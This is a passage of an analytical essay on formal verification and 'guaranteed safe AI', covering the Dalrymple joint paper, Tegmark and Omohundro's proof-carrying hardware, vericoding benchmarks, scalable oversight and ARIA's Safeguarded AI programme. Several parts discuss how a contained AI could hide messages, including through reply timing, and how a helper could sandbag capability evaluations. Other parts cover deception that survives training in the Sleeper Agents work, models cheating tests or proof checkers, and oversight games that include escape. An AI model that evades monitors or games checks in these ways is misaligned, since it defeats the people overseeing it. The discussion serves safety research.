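The paper is inconsistent about whether its approach is necessary. The abstract defines the approach by its three components, including the world model. But in the discussion, the authors concede that it "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. If researchers could prove things directly about a readable policy (a network's rule for choosing actions), they would not need the three-part design. The authors suspect this would often be harder, and give the example that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well, but they call this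 an empirical question. In the conclusion, they write only that their approach "may be necessary".

The conflict disappears if the guarantee is necessary but the design is not. Even the alternative route ends in a proof. This reading also fits the paper's concluding remark that interpretability provides weaker assurances than formal verification.

The paper also has a smaller tension over whether tests alone are enough. In the introduction, the authors call approaches based only on experiments insufficient, but a few pages later they ask developers for a safety case that uses "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments". They also describe ways to get stronger bounds from observation. For example, if two detectors each fail at most once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. Independence is hard to show, since two AI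 models trained on similar data may well miss the same attack. The authors conclude that every empirical bound depends on fairly strong assumptions, and they expect stronger guarantees to require a world model. They consider such guarantees increasingly critical for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, so tests may be enough for weaker systems.

The authors' favourite historical comparison, bridge building, supports this middle position. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. The authors credit a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering, but engineers made this improvement without machine-checked proofs about each bridge. The comparison is therefore better evidence for combining theory with measurement than for requiring a verifier at level 8 or above.

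Some of the authors' reasons for wanting proofs would hold even if tests were good. Developers have to pay for thorough evaluations again with each new model, which tempts them to test less thoroughly, while a specification and a world model can be reused for many systems. Proofs may also help rivals who do not trust each other. Ammann adds in the reply that it is hard to convince another party with test results without sharing commercially or strategically sensitive data, whereas anyone can check a proof.

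The joint paper makes the guarantee claim, that only proof or a sound bound gives a guarantee, though it is somewhat loose about what counts as a guarantee. It contains at most a hedged form of the catastrophe claim, that only proof will prevent disaster. It is incompatible with the effort claim, that only proof deserves major effort, because the authors ask only for "substantially more attention and resources" than their approach now gets. One reader of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* commented that he had criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's "more extreme claims" and then treated the joint paper as essentially the same. The joint paper differs greatly from those claims, at least on the question of other methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a later research agenda, cites the joint paper under "Guaranteed safety by design",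 which it lists as one research area among others.

### How small errors in the world model add up

The authors know that world models will be imperfect. They multiply the chances that the model gets through each of n steps without an error, which gives a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the chance of safety.

For a million steps, this comes to about 0.37 if the error chance is one in a million, and about 0.999 if it is one in a billion.

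The multiplication is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has made no earlier errors, a condition the authors do not state. Suppose a model is certain to fail exactly once in a million steps, with each step equally likely to be the one that fails. The chance of an error at any given step is one in a million, but the chance of completing all the steps without an error is zero, not 0.37. Without the condition, the chance of completing n steps without an error is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε. For a million steps, that bound is 0 when ε is one in a million and 0.999 when ε is one in a billion.

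The formula also leaves open how anyone would know ε. If people estimate it by watching the model make predictions, then 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion steps without an error. At one step per second, that would take a single machine about 95 years, or a thousand machines about five weeks. Even with the proof, someone would still need a long record of runs without errors, but for the model instead of the system.

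This move can still help a great deal. Engineers can't learn from experience how often tanks burst without letting some burst, but they can discover that pressure sometimes rises faster than 0.5 bar per second while the tank is at a harmless 3 bar. They can find errors in a world model long before a disaster, and they can reuse a well-tested fact about valves or silicon in many proofs.

The benefit is smaller when a capable AI is choosing the actions. An error rate measured on ordinary actions may greatly understate the errors on the unusual actions an AI picks, particularly if it is looking for plans that the model wrongly approves. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can spread into unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn,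 Verify, and Adapt Reliably* is more hopeful.

This 2026 paper proposes that agents learn world models that people can also analyse formally. Its supporting evidence includes earlier work in which researchers measured how far such a simplified model departs from the original. That would allow ε to be estimated during learning rather than assumed.

### What else the proofs need

Proofs need people or machines to keep checking the world model after deployment, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor, and a backup for systems that nobody can simply switch off, such as the controller of a moving car. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't lower the total risk unless people use the breaks to find and fix errors in the model. Without those fixes, a thousand periods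 of a thousand steps carry the same total risk as a million steps in a row.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that shortens the period much further. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler, more cautious one stands by. At each step, the verifier looks about two steps ahead and checks only whether the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If that is about to become impossible, the cautious controller takes over. For the tank, this would mean letting an advanced AI manage the valve as long as closing it could still prevent a burst. The verifier does not have to predict everything the AI might do in a year, but it still needs correct facts about the next two steps, and someone has to measure them.

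Ammann's own example of a good model is empirical. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate. The team found that representing the rubber with three extra springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified limit on its error, but says a monitor could detect when real play departed from it and switch to a backup.

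People also have to audit the specification, because a checker can confirm that a system obeys a rule but not that the rule is the one people wanted. The guarantee therefore depends on ordinary human oversight. The authors expect AI to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them conflict. They want collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk. Ammann goes further and does not want AI to take over the world modelling completely, because it could introduce any mistakes or bad intentions it had into the model.

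The third dependency comes from the use of AI helpers. Writing models and proofs by hand takes too much expert labour, so Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to do much of it. To keep the helpers safe, they propose using systems below "ASL-4", a category in Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels that in 2024 referred loosely to AI of human level and above. A helper that writes proofs might be trained only on mathematics and computer science, and interact only with a proof checker.

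It seems to follow, although the authors do not say so, that someone must measure whether each helper is below the threshold. The usual way is to evaluate what it can do. A more capable system could pass such an evaluation by underperforming, which is a version of the weakness the authors find in testing. Restricting the training data reduces this worry for a helper that only writes proofs, and the checker would catch its false proofs anyway. Neither protection works as well for a helper that drafts world models, because it has to know about the world and no checker can tell whether its description is true.

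Timing makes this harder. In a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, Mike Dodds of the research company Galois planned to discuss how cheaper mathematical reasoning could make verification practical at scale. He noted that the same advances may also be creating the systems that most urgently need proofs of safety. The plan therefore needs a period when AI is good enough to do the modelling but not yet too dangerous to use for it, and people would have to rely on evaluations to tell whether that period had ended.

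### Hatfield-Dodds's objections and Ammann's reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds accepts the portfolio but thinks supporters of proof oversell their part of it. In his October 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he called a portfolio "really valuable in such a new field" and formal verification an important part of it. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use. It mostly fills in test templates at random, as at level 3 of the scale, but it can also verify some programs.

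One of his objections is that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large network, the billions of learned numbers inside it. Verification tools cannot handle that many, and proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real program. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI does not require such proofs. The verifier checks the AI's proposed actions against the world model, so nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally.

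Hatfield-Dodds objects that this design only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather that person spent the time listing specific threats and checking whether each one is serious. The joint paper contains two replies. One is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that anyone can write down enough of them. Most other methods also offer weaker guarantees, so they can tolerate more gaps in their assumptions.

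The other reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker's model only has to be good enough for one plan to work, while a verifier's model has to be right about every plan the verifier approves. The attacker's model might also consist of learned numbers that no person could audit.

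Ammann applies her point about cautious models to the DNA example that Hatfield-Dodds had ridiculed. She argues that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a body. Because the test is cautious, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also depend on laboratory knowledge of those proteins, and it would not cover toxins that do damage without infecting anyone. Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

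In a comment under her reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that people could find cautious models that were still useful "risible", and the whole agenda "vaporware". He said he would love to see a demonstration project that proved him wrong. He also thought monitoring a running system was an excellent idea, but pointless if people really had a guarantee. That depends on what "guarantee" means, because one that holds under stated assumptions gives people a reason to monitor those assumptions. But many people who hear "guaranteed safe" will not expect any assumptions, so the name makes objections like his more likely.

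His sharpest complaint was about how supporters argue. They talk about closed, well-understood settings when discussing feasibility, but about powerful general AI when discussing importance. They also present proof as a complement to current practice while describing current practice as irresponsible. He granted that these statements often come from different people, but the joint paper itself contains an example of the first switch. One of its easy early targets is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", which is feasible and could require little more than a list. One of its worked examples is an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Stopping a new pathogen would take this second system, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

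On the question of scope, Ammann argues only that guaranteed safe AI is worth serious investment, not that it is certain to succeed or would solve all AI risk. It is meant for AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but not so advanced that it can discover new physics by thought alone. People would keep such an AI contained and use it for tasks they understand well, such as running power grids and supply chains. If the AI might hide messages in its answers, they could require a proof that its solution is the only correct one, so that it could only give that answer or refuse. A commenter noted that the AI could still send signals by varying how long it took to reply.

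Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber was more hopeful in The Cognitive Revolution interview. He agreed that chatbots were out of reach for now, but imagined starting with infrastructure and software and expanding as the tools improved. If he is right, chatbot users might need to rely on evaluations and alignment training only until proofs arrive, whereas if Ammann is right, those methods will remain the main protection permanently, at least for the kind of AI that most people use. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover if people could use such AI only where they could verify its answers. Neither Ammann nor the joint paper gives a figure.

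Omohundro also commented on Ammann's reply, thanking her for an excellent response and adding that "*any* approach" to safety that works against powerful AI must use formal verification. Elsewhere, he called alignment work and red-teaming "very interesting and valuable", but said he had seen no other proposals for dealing with the problems real AI systems were likely to cause in the next few years. He and Ammann had signed the same call for a portfolio, but she saw proof as one critical part of it, while he thought nothing in it would work against powerful AI without proof.

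## What Tegmark and Omohundro have backed since 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro signed the joint paper but kept their own plan. Since then, Tegmark has tried to show that AI can write programs together with proofs, while Omohundro has focused on the chips, devices and rules that would put those proofs to use.

### From a trained network to a chip that checks proofs

In the plan, AI discovers an algorithm and writes it out as code with a proof, and hardware runs only code whose proof passes a check. Suppose a company trains a neural network to run the tank's inlet valve, and the network learns to keep the tank fuller than the engineer's rule does. Tegmark and Omohundro would have the company extract the algorithm from the network rather than connect the network directly to the valve.

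They describe two ways to do this. The first is for a language model to write down what it knows as code, but they worry that only an AGI may be able to do this for all its knowledge, which would make the method available too late. The second is mechanistic interpretability, in which a separate AI with access to every number in the network would work out what the network does and rewrite it as an ordinary program. For the tank, the program might be a few lines that close the valve at a threshold based on how fast the pressure has been rising. People would write the specification with AI's help, and an AI would search for a proof that the program meets it.

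The guarantee here doesn't depend on interpretability being accurate. If the tool misreads the network, the program may run the tank less efficiently than the network would have, but the proof still holds because it is about the program. A misreading matters much more when someone uses interpretability to decide whether a network is honest, because it could let a dangerous system through.

The result is proof-carrying code, which supplies its proof on demand. Provably compliant hardware is a device that provably meets its own specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key. A compliant AI chip would run the proof checker on a program's proof and refuse to execute the program if the check failed. The operating system could record which proofs had passed, so each program would need checking only once. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not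 the checker.

They want a global industry standard that makes all powerful chips work this way, with stricter specifications for riskier uses. A terrorist who downloaded an open model could then run it only within the limits the chip enforced. Chips could also work only in a permitted location, or only with a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could shut an AI down by withholding them.

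This depends on hardware that an attacker cannot alter. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, acceleration and electric fields, and chips that delete their secret keys when they detect tampering. They would like a proof that the sensors catch every physically possible attack, but list this as a research problem. Chips that companies have already sold would still run any program.

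### Why the deployed system would not be a neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified code to perform as well as a trained neural network, because the network's advantage over ordinary programs ends when training does. Neural networks learn well because a slight change to any of their numbers changes the error only slightly, so training can adjust billions of numbers at once to reduce it. Ordinary programs can't be trained this way, since changing one symbol usually breaks them.

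Proving things about the network itself is much harder. Omohundro gave a small example in the LessWrong discussion of a 2024 post he wrote with Ben Goldhaber. It involves interval arithmetic, a common method that tracks the range of values each step of a calculation could produce. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a simple version of the method treats the two x's as unrelated and allows anything from −1 to 1. Over billions of steps, these overestimates can make the final bound useless. Better methods track how the values depend on each other, but a commenter pointed out that tracking every dependency takes exponentially long.

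In reply, Omohundro proposed leaving the network as it is and requiring it to produce a program, or a simple control policy, with a proof. He wrote that a network that could not do this "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter thought this rule would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous use.

The dispute depends on how much of a network's ability people can extract. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark noted that cats cannot code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectured that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting its knowledge as verified code. He gave no measurements for this. People are also much better at recognising a face than at writing down how they do it, so some abilities may be hard to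 extract even from a very intelligent system.

In his 2023 talk, Tegmark suggested another way to reduce how much has to be proved. He said most of a large language model's trillion or so parameters store facts, so engineers could move the facts into a database and prove things only about the small algorithmic part that remained. That would help, but the facts can matter to safety too, since a provably correct route planner with a wrong map can still send a car into a river.

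### What the vericoding results measure

Tegmark calls the middle step of the plan "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested how well language models do this. They collected 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust.

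One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones, and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. The model fills in the missing code and proof. A script then rejects submissions that use known ways of cheating, such as telling the checker to assume the conclusion, and the checker examines the remaining submissions. If an attempt fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

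| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark quotes the figures in the middle column, which are higher than anyone would have achieved with one model. He also says that success on an easier task, proving existing code correct, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But the 68% came from one model and the 96% from several combined. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, still a large improvement.

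Lean is harder partly because Dafny and Verus pass many proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to build the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models' Lean training was mostly on mathematics. Scores depend on the tasks too. On *AlgoVeri* (2026), which covers 77 classical algorithms with identical specifications in all three languages, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 40.3% in Dafny.

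By May 2026, the Lean figure was badly out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) retested models on 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen from the better-quality sources. Together, the nine models of 2025 had solved about 31% of these. GPT-5.4 alone solved 24.6% without reasoning or tools. When Yao let it reason, search Lean's mathematics library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% within ten model calls, at about 15 cents per task, and 95.0% within fifty. Yao concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code.

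The original tasks are small. Most ask for a single function, and a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues found that longer programs were more likely to fail. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark mentions a more realistic project, in which his collaborators are verifying the messaging app Signal.

The benchmark also supplies the specifications, so it does not test whether an AI can work out what people want. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and found that another 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of these successes, the AI had therefore met a specification that did not match what its writers meant.

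### Tegmark's study of oversight

Tegmark has also studied scalable oversight, which does not involve proof. In this method, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, models it as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent trying to get past it.

They gave each AI a separate rating for each role, using the formula chess organisations use. A guard rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so a guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They then compared these ratings with general-ability scores from a public chatbot leaderboard. In their model, the rating stays flat while an AI is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as it becomes more capable, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps.

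Oversight can also work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. The difference in ability is smaller at each stage, but every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for four games, assuming that the final AI was 400 points above the trusted model in general ability. They estimated success rates of 51.7% for debates before a judge, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

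Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a possible method that engineers can improve. They call the debate results promising because judges got better with general ability while debaters did not, and they recommend designing oversight tasks with that property. But they also want estimates like theirs to inform decisions about whether to build superhuman AI. They call the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly supported the first nuclear test only after estimating the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000. By that standard, a 90% failure rate would rule out building superhuman AI.

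Even a much lower failure rate might not be enough if people had to rely on oversight repeatedly. With a 1% chance of permanent failure each month, the chance of keeping control would fall to 50% in less than six years.

The study is still weak evidence that oversight cannot work. The researchers instructed models to play deceptive roles in simplified games and extrapolated from one stage of oversight to several. Real oversight could do better or worse than they estimated, so the estimates are not sound bounds and would not count as a guarantee even if they were encouraging.

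### How a halt fits an "only path" view

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, also gives companies credit for methods other than proof. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Companies gain marks for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for letting outsiders review the tests. Tegmark and Omohundro consider such tests insufficient, but demanding them from companies that already release systems without proofs is consistent with that view.

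In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement does not require a proof, though one might help create that consensus. In his talk the following month, Tegmark argued that people could cure cancer and travel to the stars with controllable "tool AI" if they took the time to work out how.

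A halt is compatible with the claim that proof is the only path to *controllable AGI*, because a world that stops AGI development has no AGI to control. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that only proof will prevent catastrophe, since a lasting halt would prevent it too. A halt is also in tension with Tegmark's conjecture about extraction. If AI becomes good at exporting its knowledge only as it approaches superintelligence, a halt might stop development before the plan works well. Yao's results make this less of a problem for writing proofs, which existing models already do well, but the results do not show that models can extract everything a powerful network has learned.

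### Why Omohundro starts with infrastructure

Omohundro expects less from a halt. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro argued that if the United States paused, China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up. In the comments, Omohundro said he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and would welcome one. But he thought it would bring only a short delay, and that the delay would have lasting value only if people used it to build provable safety.

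This pessimism about stopping AI partly explains why Omohundro puts infrastructure above alignment. A company can align only the models it controls. In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, he points out that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times and could retrain them on consumer hardware. He also writes that alignment "has only been partially successful so far".

He therefore wants protection at the point where an AI acts. A software "harness" would check each proposed action against formal rules before carrying it out, as would secured drones, laboratories and data centres. These checks would work whatever the AI's motives, and would also stop people from misusing an obedient AI.

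These devices would offer less protection against persuasion. A commenter on the 2024 post imagined living in an impregnable fortress and giving up his goals because an AI had sent him a brilliant but mistaken philosophical argument, without any device breaking a rule. Omohundro agreed that society would eventually have to face such questions, but thought the immediate problem was that voting, banking and communication systems were easy to attack.

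He also rejects the common proposal to keep "humans in the loop" to approve an AI's actions. He thinks people are too slow and that this power would make them targets for bribery, blackmail and manipulation. His alternative is "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people write the rules and machines enforce them. This moves human judgement from individual decisions to the specification, where a mistake would affect every decision made under it.

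Evaluations play only a small part in his plans, which fits his view that testing is useful only as a first pass. The 2024 post lists fourteen useful projects and mentions evaluations only in a suggestion to build detailed simulations of existing evaluation workflows.

Most of the other projects are preparations for better AI. Goldhaber and Omohundro expected that by 2026 an AI with a specification to work from might build in an afternoon what took a software team a year in 2024. So they wanted people to build libraries of safety specifications and formal models of each branch of engineering. They also expected governments to act only after a major attack, so they wanted detailed plans ready in advance.

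One of the projects was a mechanical lock proven impossible to pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author the 2024 joint paper, thought this was an excellent test of the whole approach. He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would. Another co-author of the joint paper took the bet, but later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project with a physical component had started in the previous six months.

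### The forecast about automated proof

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI did not yet have all the abilities their plan required, but "trends suggest that it soon will". As evidence, they noted that AI provers had proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. In the 2024 post, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected that in about two years AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs.

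Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 forecast about automating proof has held up very well. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, in some cases with complete proofs in Lean.

People have been much slower to use the proofs. The 2024 post described a hopeful scenario in which, starting in 2025, a specially trained model would write verified replacements for existing programs, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". In May 2026, Yao still described formal verification as rare in production systems. Meanwhile, attackers' tools had improved. Yao reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and that Anthropic held it back from public release. This supports the 2023 warning that powerful AI would find the flaws in ordinary software,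 and it means that defenders are starting late on rebuilding that software.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of one benchmark for verified code in Lean, notes that researchers have far fewer benchmarks for verified code than for mathematics, and that strong results in mathematics need not carry over to programs. Yao's 95% suggests that the gap in results is closing for small programs.

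Even if AI can prove anything provable, a larger difficulty is that nobody has an agreed statement of "this AI will not harm people" to prove. A famous conjecture has an exact statement, so mathematicians agree that a proof of it settles the question. People can use a better prover to find out whether a system meets a specification, but not to decide which harms they would accept or to check whether they have forgotten one.

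AI can help draft specifications. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a benchmark called VERINA tests models on writing specifications as well as code and proofs. Researchers can compare a draft with a known answer on a benchmark, but they have no such answer for a new safety problem.

This problem came up quickly with the lock. Before settling the bet, the participants had to discuss what "picking" meant, and one asked about a robot arm that took the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. A commenter who had worked on provable security in cryptography warned that, after decades of practice, researchers in that field still published proofs that turned out to be wrong, or correct proofs based on a bad definition of security.

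In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro responded by proposing to start with properties that are easier to specify, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This is a sensible place to start, and far easier than defining harm. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so people would still have to decide how the rule should treat such cases.

### How the two men rank the methods

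Tegmark's and Omohundro's proposals imply a ranking of approaches, though neither man has published one. Tegmark's first choice is to hold off on superintelligence and use tool AI. If people do deploy powerful systems, he prefers verified code to neural networks. He ranks other methods that might quantify the risk below that, including his work on oversight. He considers evaluations a minimum requirement and alignment training valuable but inadequate.

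Omohundro would also prefer that the world stop, but he does not expect it to, so he ranks provable hardware and infrastructure first among the options he considers realistic. He gives testing and alignment training supporting roles, and ranks human approval of individual actions last because he thinks it could make things worse. In an online comment, he called formal modelling "the only practical way" to get assurance that adversaries cannot break a system's safety criteria.

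Tegmark is therefore more willing to study methods without proofs, while Omohundro is more willing to let an untrusted AI run if secured devices check what it does. Tegmark's plan also depends on governments stopping an AI race that companies want to win, whereas Omohundro's depends on companies and governments replacing much of the world's software and hardware while the race continues.

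## How davidad moved from a required gatekeeper to tools for aligned AI

Davidad, the lead author of the joint paper, had public money to test his own version of the plan through the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK research agency. In 2024, the programme aimed to require a checked proof before powerful AI could act. By mid-2026, it was building verification tools for AI agents to use. Davidad had handed over its leadership by then, and he thought ordinary alignment training would probably work.

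### Two tests for releasing a model

In his 2024 programme thesis for ARIA, davidad compares the test that developers use with the one he wanted. In an evaluation, the evaluator picks a finite set Q of questions, samples the model's answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. The developer releases the model if the rate is no higher than some limit p:

average over the questions q in Q of P(unsafe answer to q) ≤ p

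Davidad wanted a limit that holds across an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions C:

for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome starting from C) ≤ p

A low average risk can hide a serious failure. Suppose p is 1%, and a model always answers five questions out of 1,000 unsafely and the rest safely. It passes because its average risk is 0.5%, but anyone who asks one of those five questions gets an unsafe answer. It would fail davidad's test, which allows no starting condition to carry a risk above 1%.

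The evaluation also gives very little information about questions outside Q. Users can phrase requests in endless ways and build a model into software that calls it repeatedly, which creates even more untested situations. Davidad thought red-teaming had the same weakness, since even ingenious attackers "cannot try everything".

The pressure tank's controller passes the kind of test he wanted, because its proof covers all of the infinitely many starting pressures up to 10 bar. But somebody has to choose which conditions a proof covers, and this one does not cover a tank that starts at 11 bar. For a general-purpose AI, the equivalent choice is which users, tasks and surroundings count as plausible.

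### How the gatekeeper would work

A gatekeeper is a safeguard, built with the help of AI, that lets another AI system act only after a checker has accepted a proof certificate. One of davidad's examples was balancing an electricity grid. Engineers would describe the grid to AI assistants, which would draft a mathematical model of it and a safety specification. Human experts would audit both. A specification might limit the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

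A training process would then turn a powerful general model into a narrower neural network that runs the grid and is easier to verify. Another adapted model would search for a proof that this network meets the specification. The proof would consist of statements of the form "if the grid satisfies condition A now, the probability that it satisfies condition B later lies between these two numbers". A simple, formally verified checker would accept or reject the proof.

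This design also used other methods. It included a monitor and a backup controller, as in the joint paper, and davidad listed red-teaming among the activities the programme's software should support.

He described the AI assistants as human-level or close to it. A proof checker cannot catch a false model of the grid, so human auditors must catch it, and they can check an assistant's work more easily if the assistant is not much smarter than they are.

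After public feedback, davidad also relaxed the programme's standard of proof. In addition to sound bounds, the revised thesis accepts the joint paper's weaker, asymptotic guarantees, provided that an adversarial search for worst cases supports them. This lowered the entry requirement from level 9 to level 7 on that paper's scale of verifiers, so a gatekeeper could let a system through without a guarantee in the strict sense.

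### Fifteen years and five per cent

A gatekeeper offers no protection from developers who do not use one, so davidad's plan needed governments and leading developers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The agreement would last until those systems had built good enough defences against rogue AI. After that, he thought it would be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents". So even in 2024, he treated the proof requirement as a temporary measure for a dangerous period.

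He thought such an agreement was realistic if people came to believe that the plan would take less than 15 years and that, along the way, the guaranteed systems would deliver more than 5% of the economic value that unconstrained AI could.

These thresholds came from a simplified game-theoretic model. Davidad estimated that people expected the plan to take 30 years and to yield 3% of the value. With those expectations, the players would rather all race than all cooperate. He hoped a successful programme would change the expectations to 13 years and 6%, which would turn the game into a stag hunt, where each player is willing to cooperate as long as the others do. He estimated that the true figures after a successful programme would be 10 years and 20%.

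These numbers were all assumptions, and the programme was partly meant to change people's minds about them. It aimed to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow field where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds.

In a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad said people could use even a superintelligence safely by keeping it in a secure container and giving it only problems with a single correct answer. Ammann also uses the single-answer restriction as a safeguard against hidden messages. To get a single best design for a protective mask, for example, people would fix its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as having the smoothest possible shape.

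He guessed that tasks of this kind generate between 5% and 12% of GDP. This is the closest answer to the commenter's question to Ammann about how much valuable work such methods could cover. The estimate does not show that the plan met its own condition, because the 2024 threshold was a share of what unconstrained AI could produce, which might be much more than today's economy produces.

### "In combination" and "in isolation"

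In the thesis, davidad writes that current safety techniques bring incremental benefits but "cannot be relied upon to ensure safety, even in combination". ARIA's public launch page for the programme, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), says more mildly that current techniques "can't be relied upon in isolation".

Both wordings are davidad's. The launch page presents its softer sentence as a direct quotation from him, and the thesis names him as its author.

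The launch page and the thesis do not contradict each other, since techniques that are unreliable together are also unreliable one at a time. But the launch page leaves open the possibility that training, testing and oversight could together be enough, while the thesis rules it out. Many people who work on those methods would agree with everything on the launch page.

Davidad supports the stronger wording with a single citation, to *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to be deceptive and found that the deception survived safety training. This is a good reason not to rely on safety training to remove existing deception, but it is much weaker support for a claim about every combination of training, testing, monitoring and containment.

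In a friendlier passage of the thesis about other people's work, davidad calls the programme "deeply complementary" to the UK's AI Safety Institute, whose technical work directly informs policy, and writes that all these efforts are "jointly needed". In the terms used earlier, he made the guarantee claim, at least leaned towards the catastrophe claim, and rejected the effort claim.

### Why the programme changed course in November 2025

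The largest award was to go to one organisation that would adapt frontier models to do the gatekeeper's modelling, proving and training. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad concluded shortly before applications closed that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They did, and ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tools for writing models and checking proofs.

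Davidad changed his approach because of the speed of AI progress. He said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed the same. He now expected commercial models to acquire most of the abilities the programme had planned to fund.

Davidad dropped the specialised AI because general-purpose AI would soon be able to do its job, which is not a reason to value proofs less. ARIA wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged".

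The first plan had concentrated on controllers for physical systems such as power grids, but davidad now wanted tools that could also verify software and computer hardware and help people oversee long research projects carried out by AI. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

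He also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their models. A model rewarded for passing a set of tests can learn to pass them by cheating. Cheating a proof checker is much harder, because a valid proof has to cover every case. Formal verification would then become part of alignment training, which the 2024 thesis had treated as unreliable.

### What the 2026 thesis leaves out

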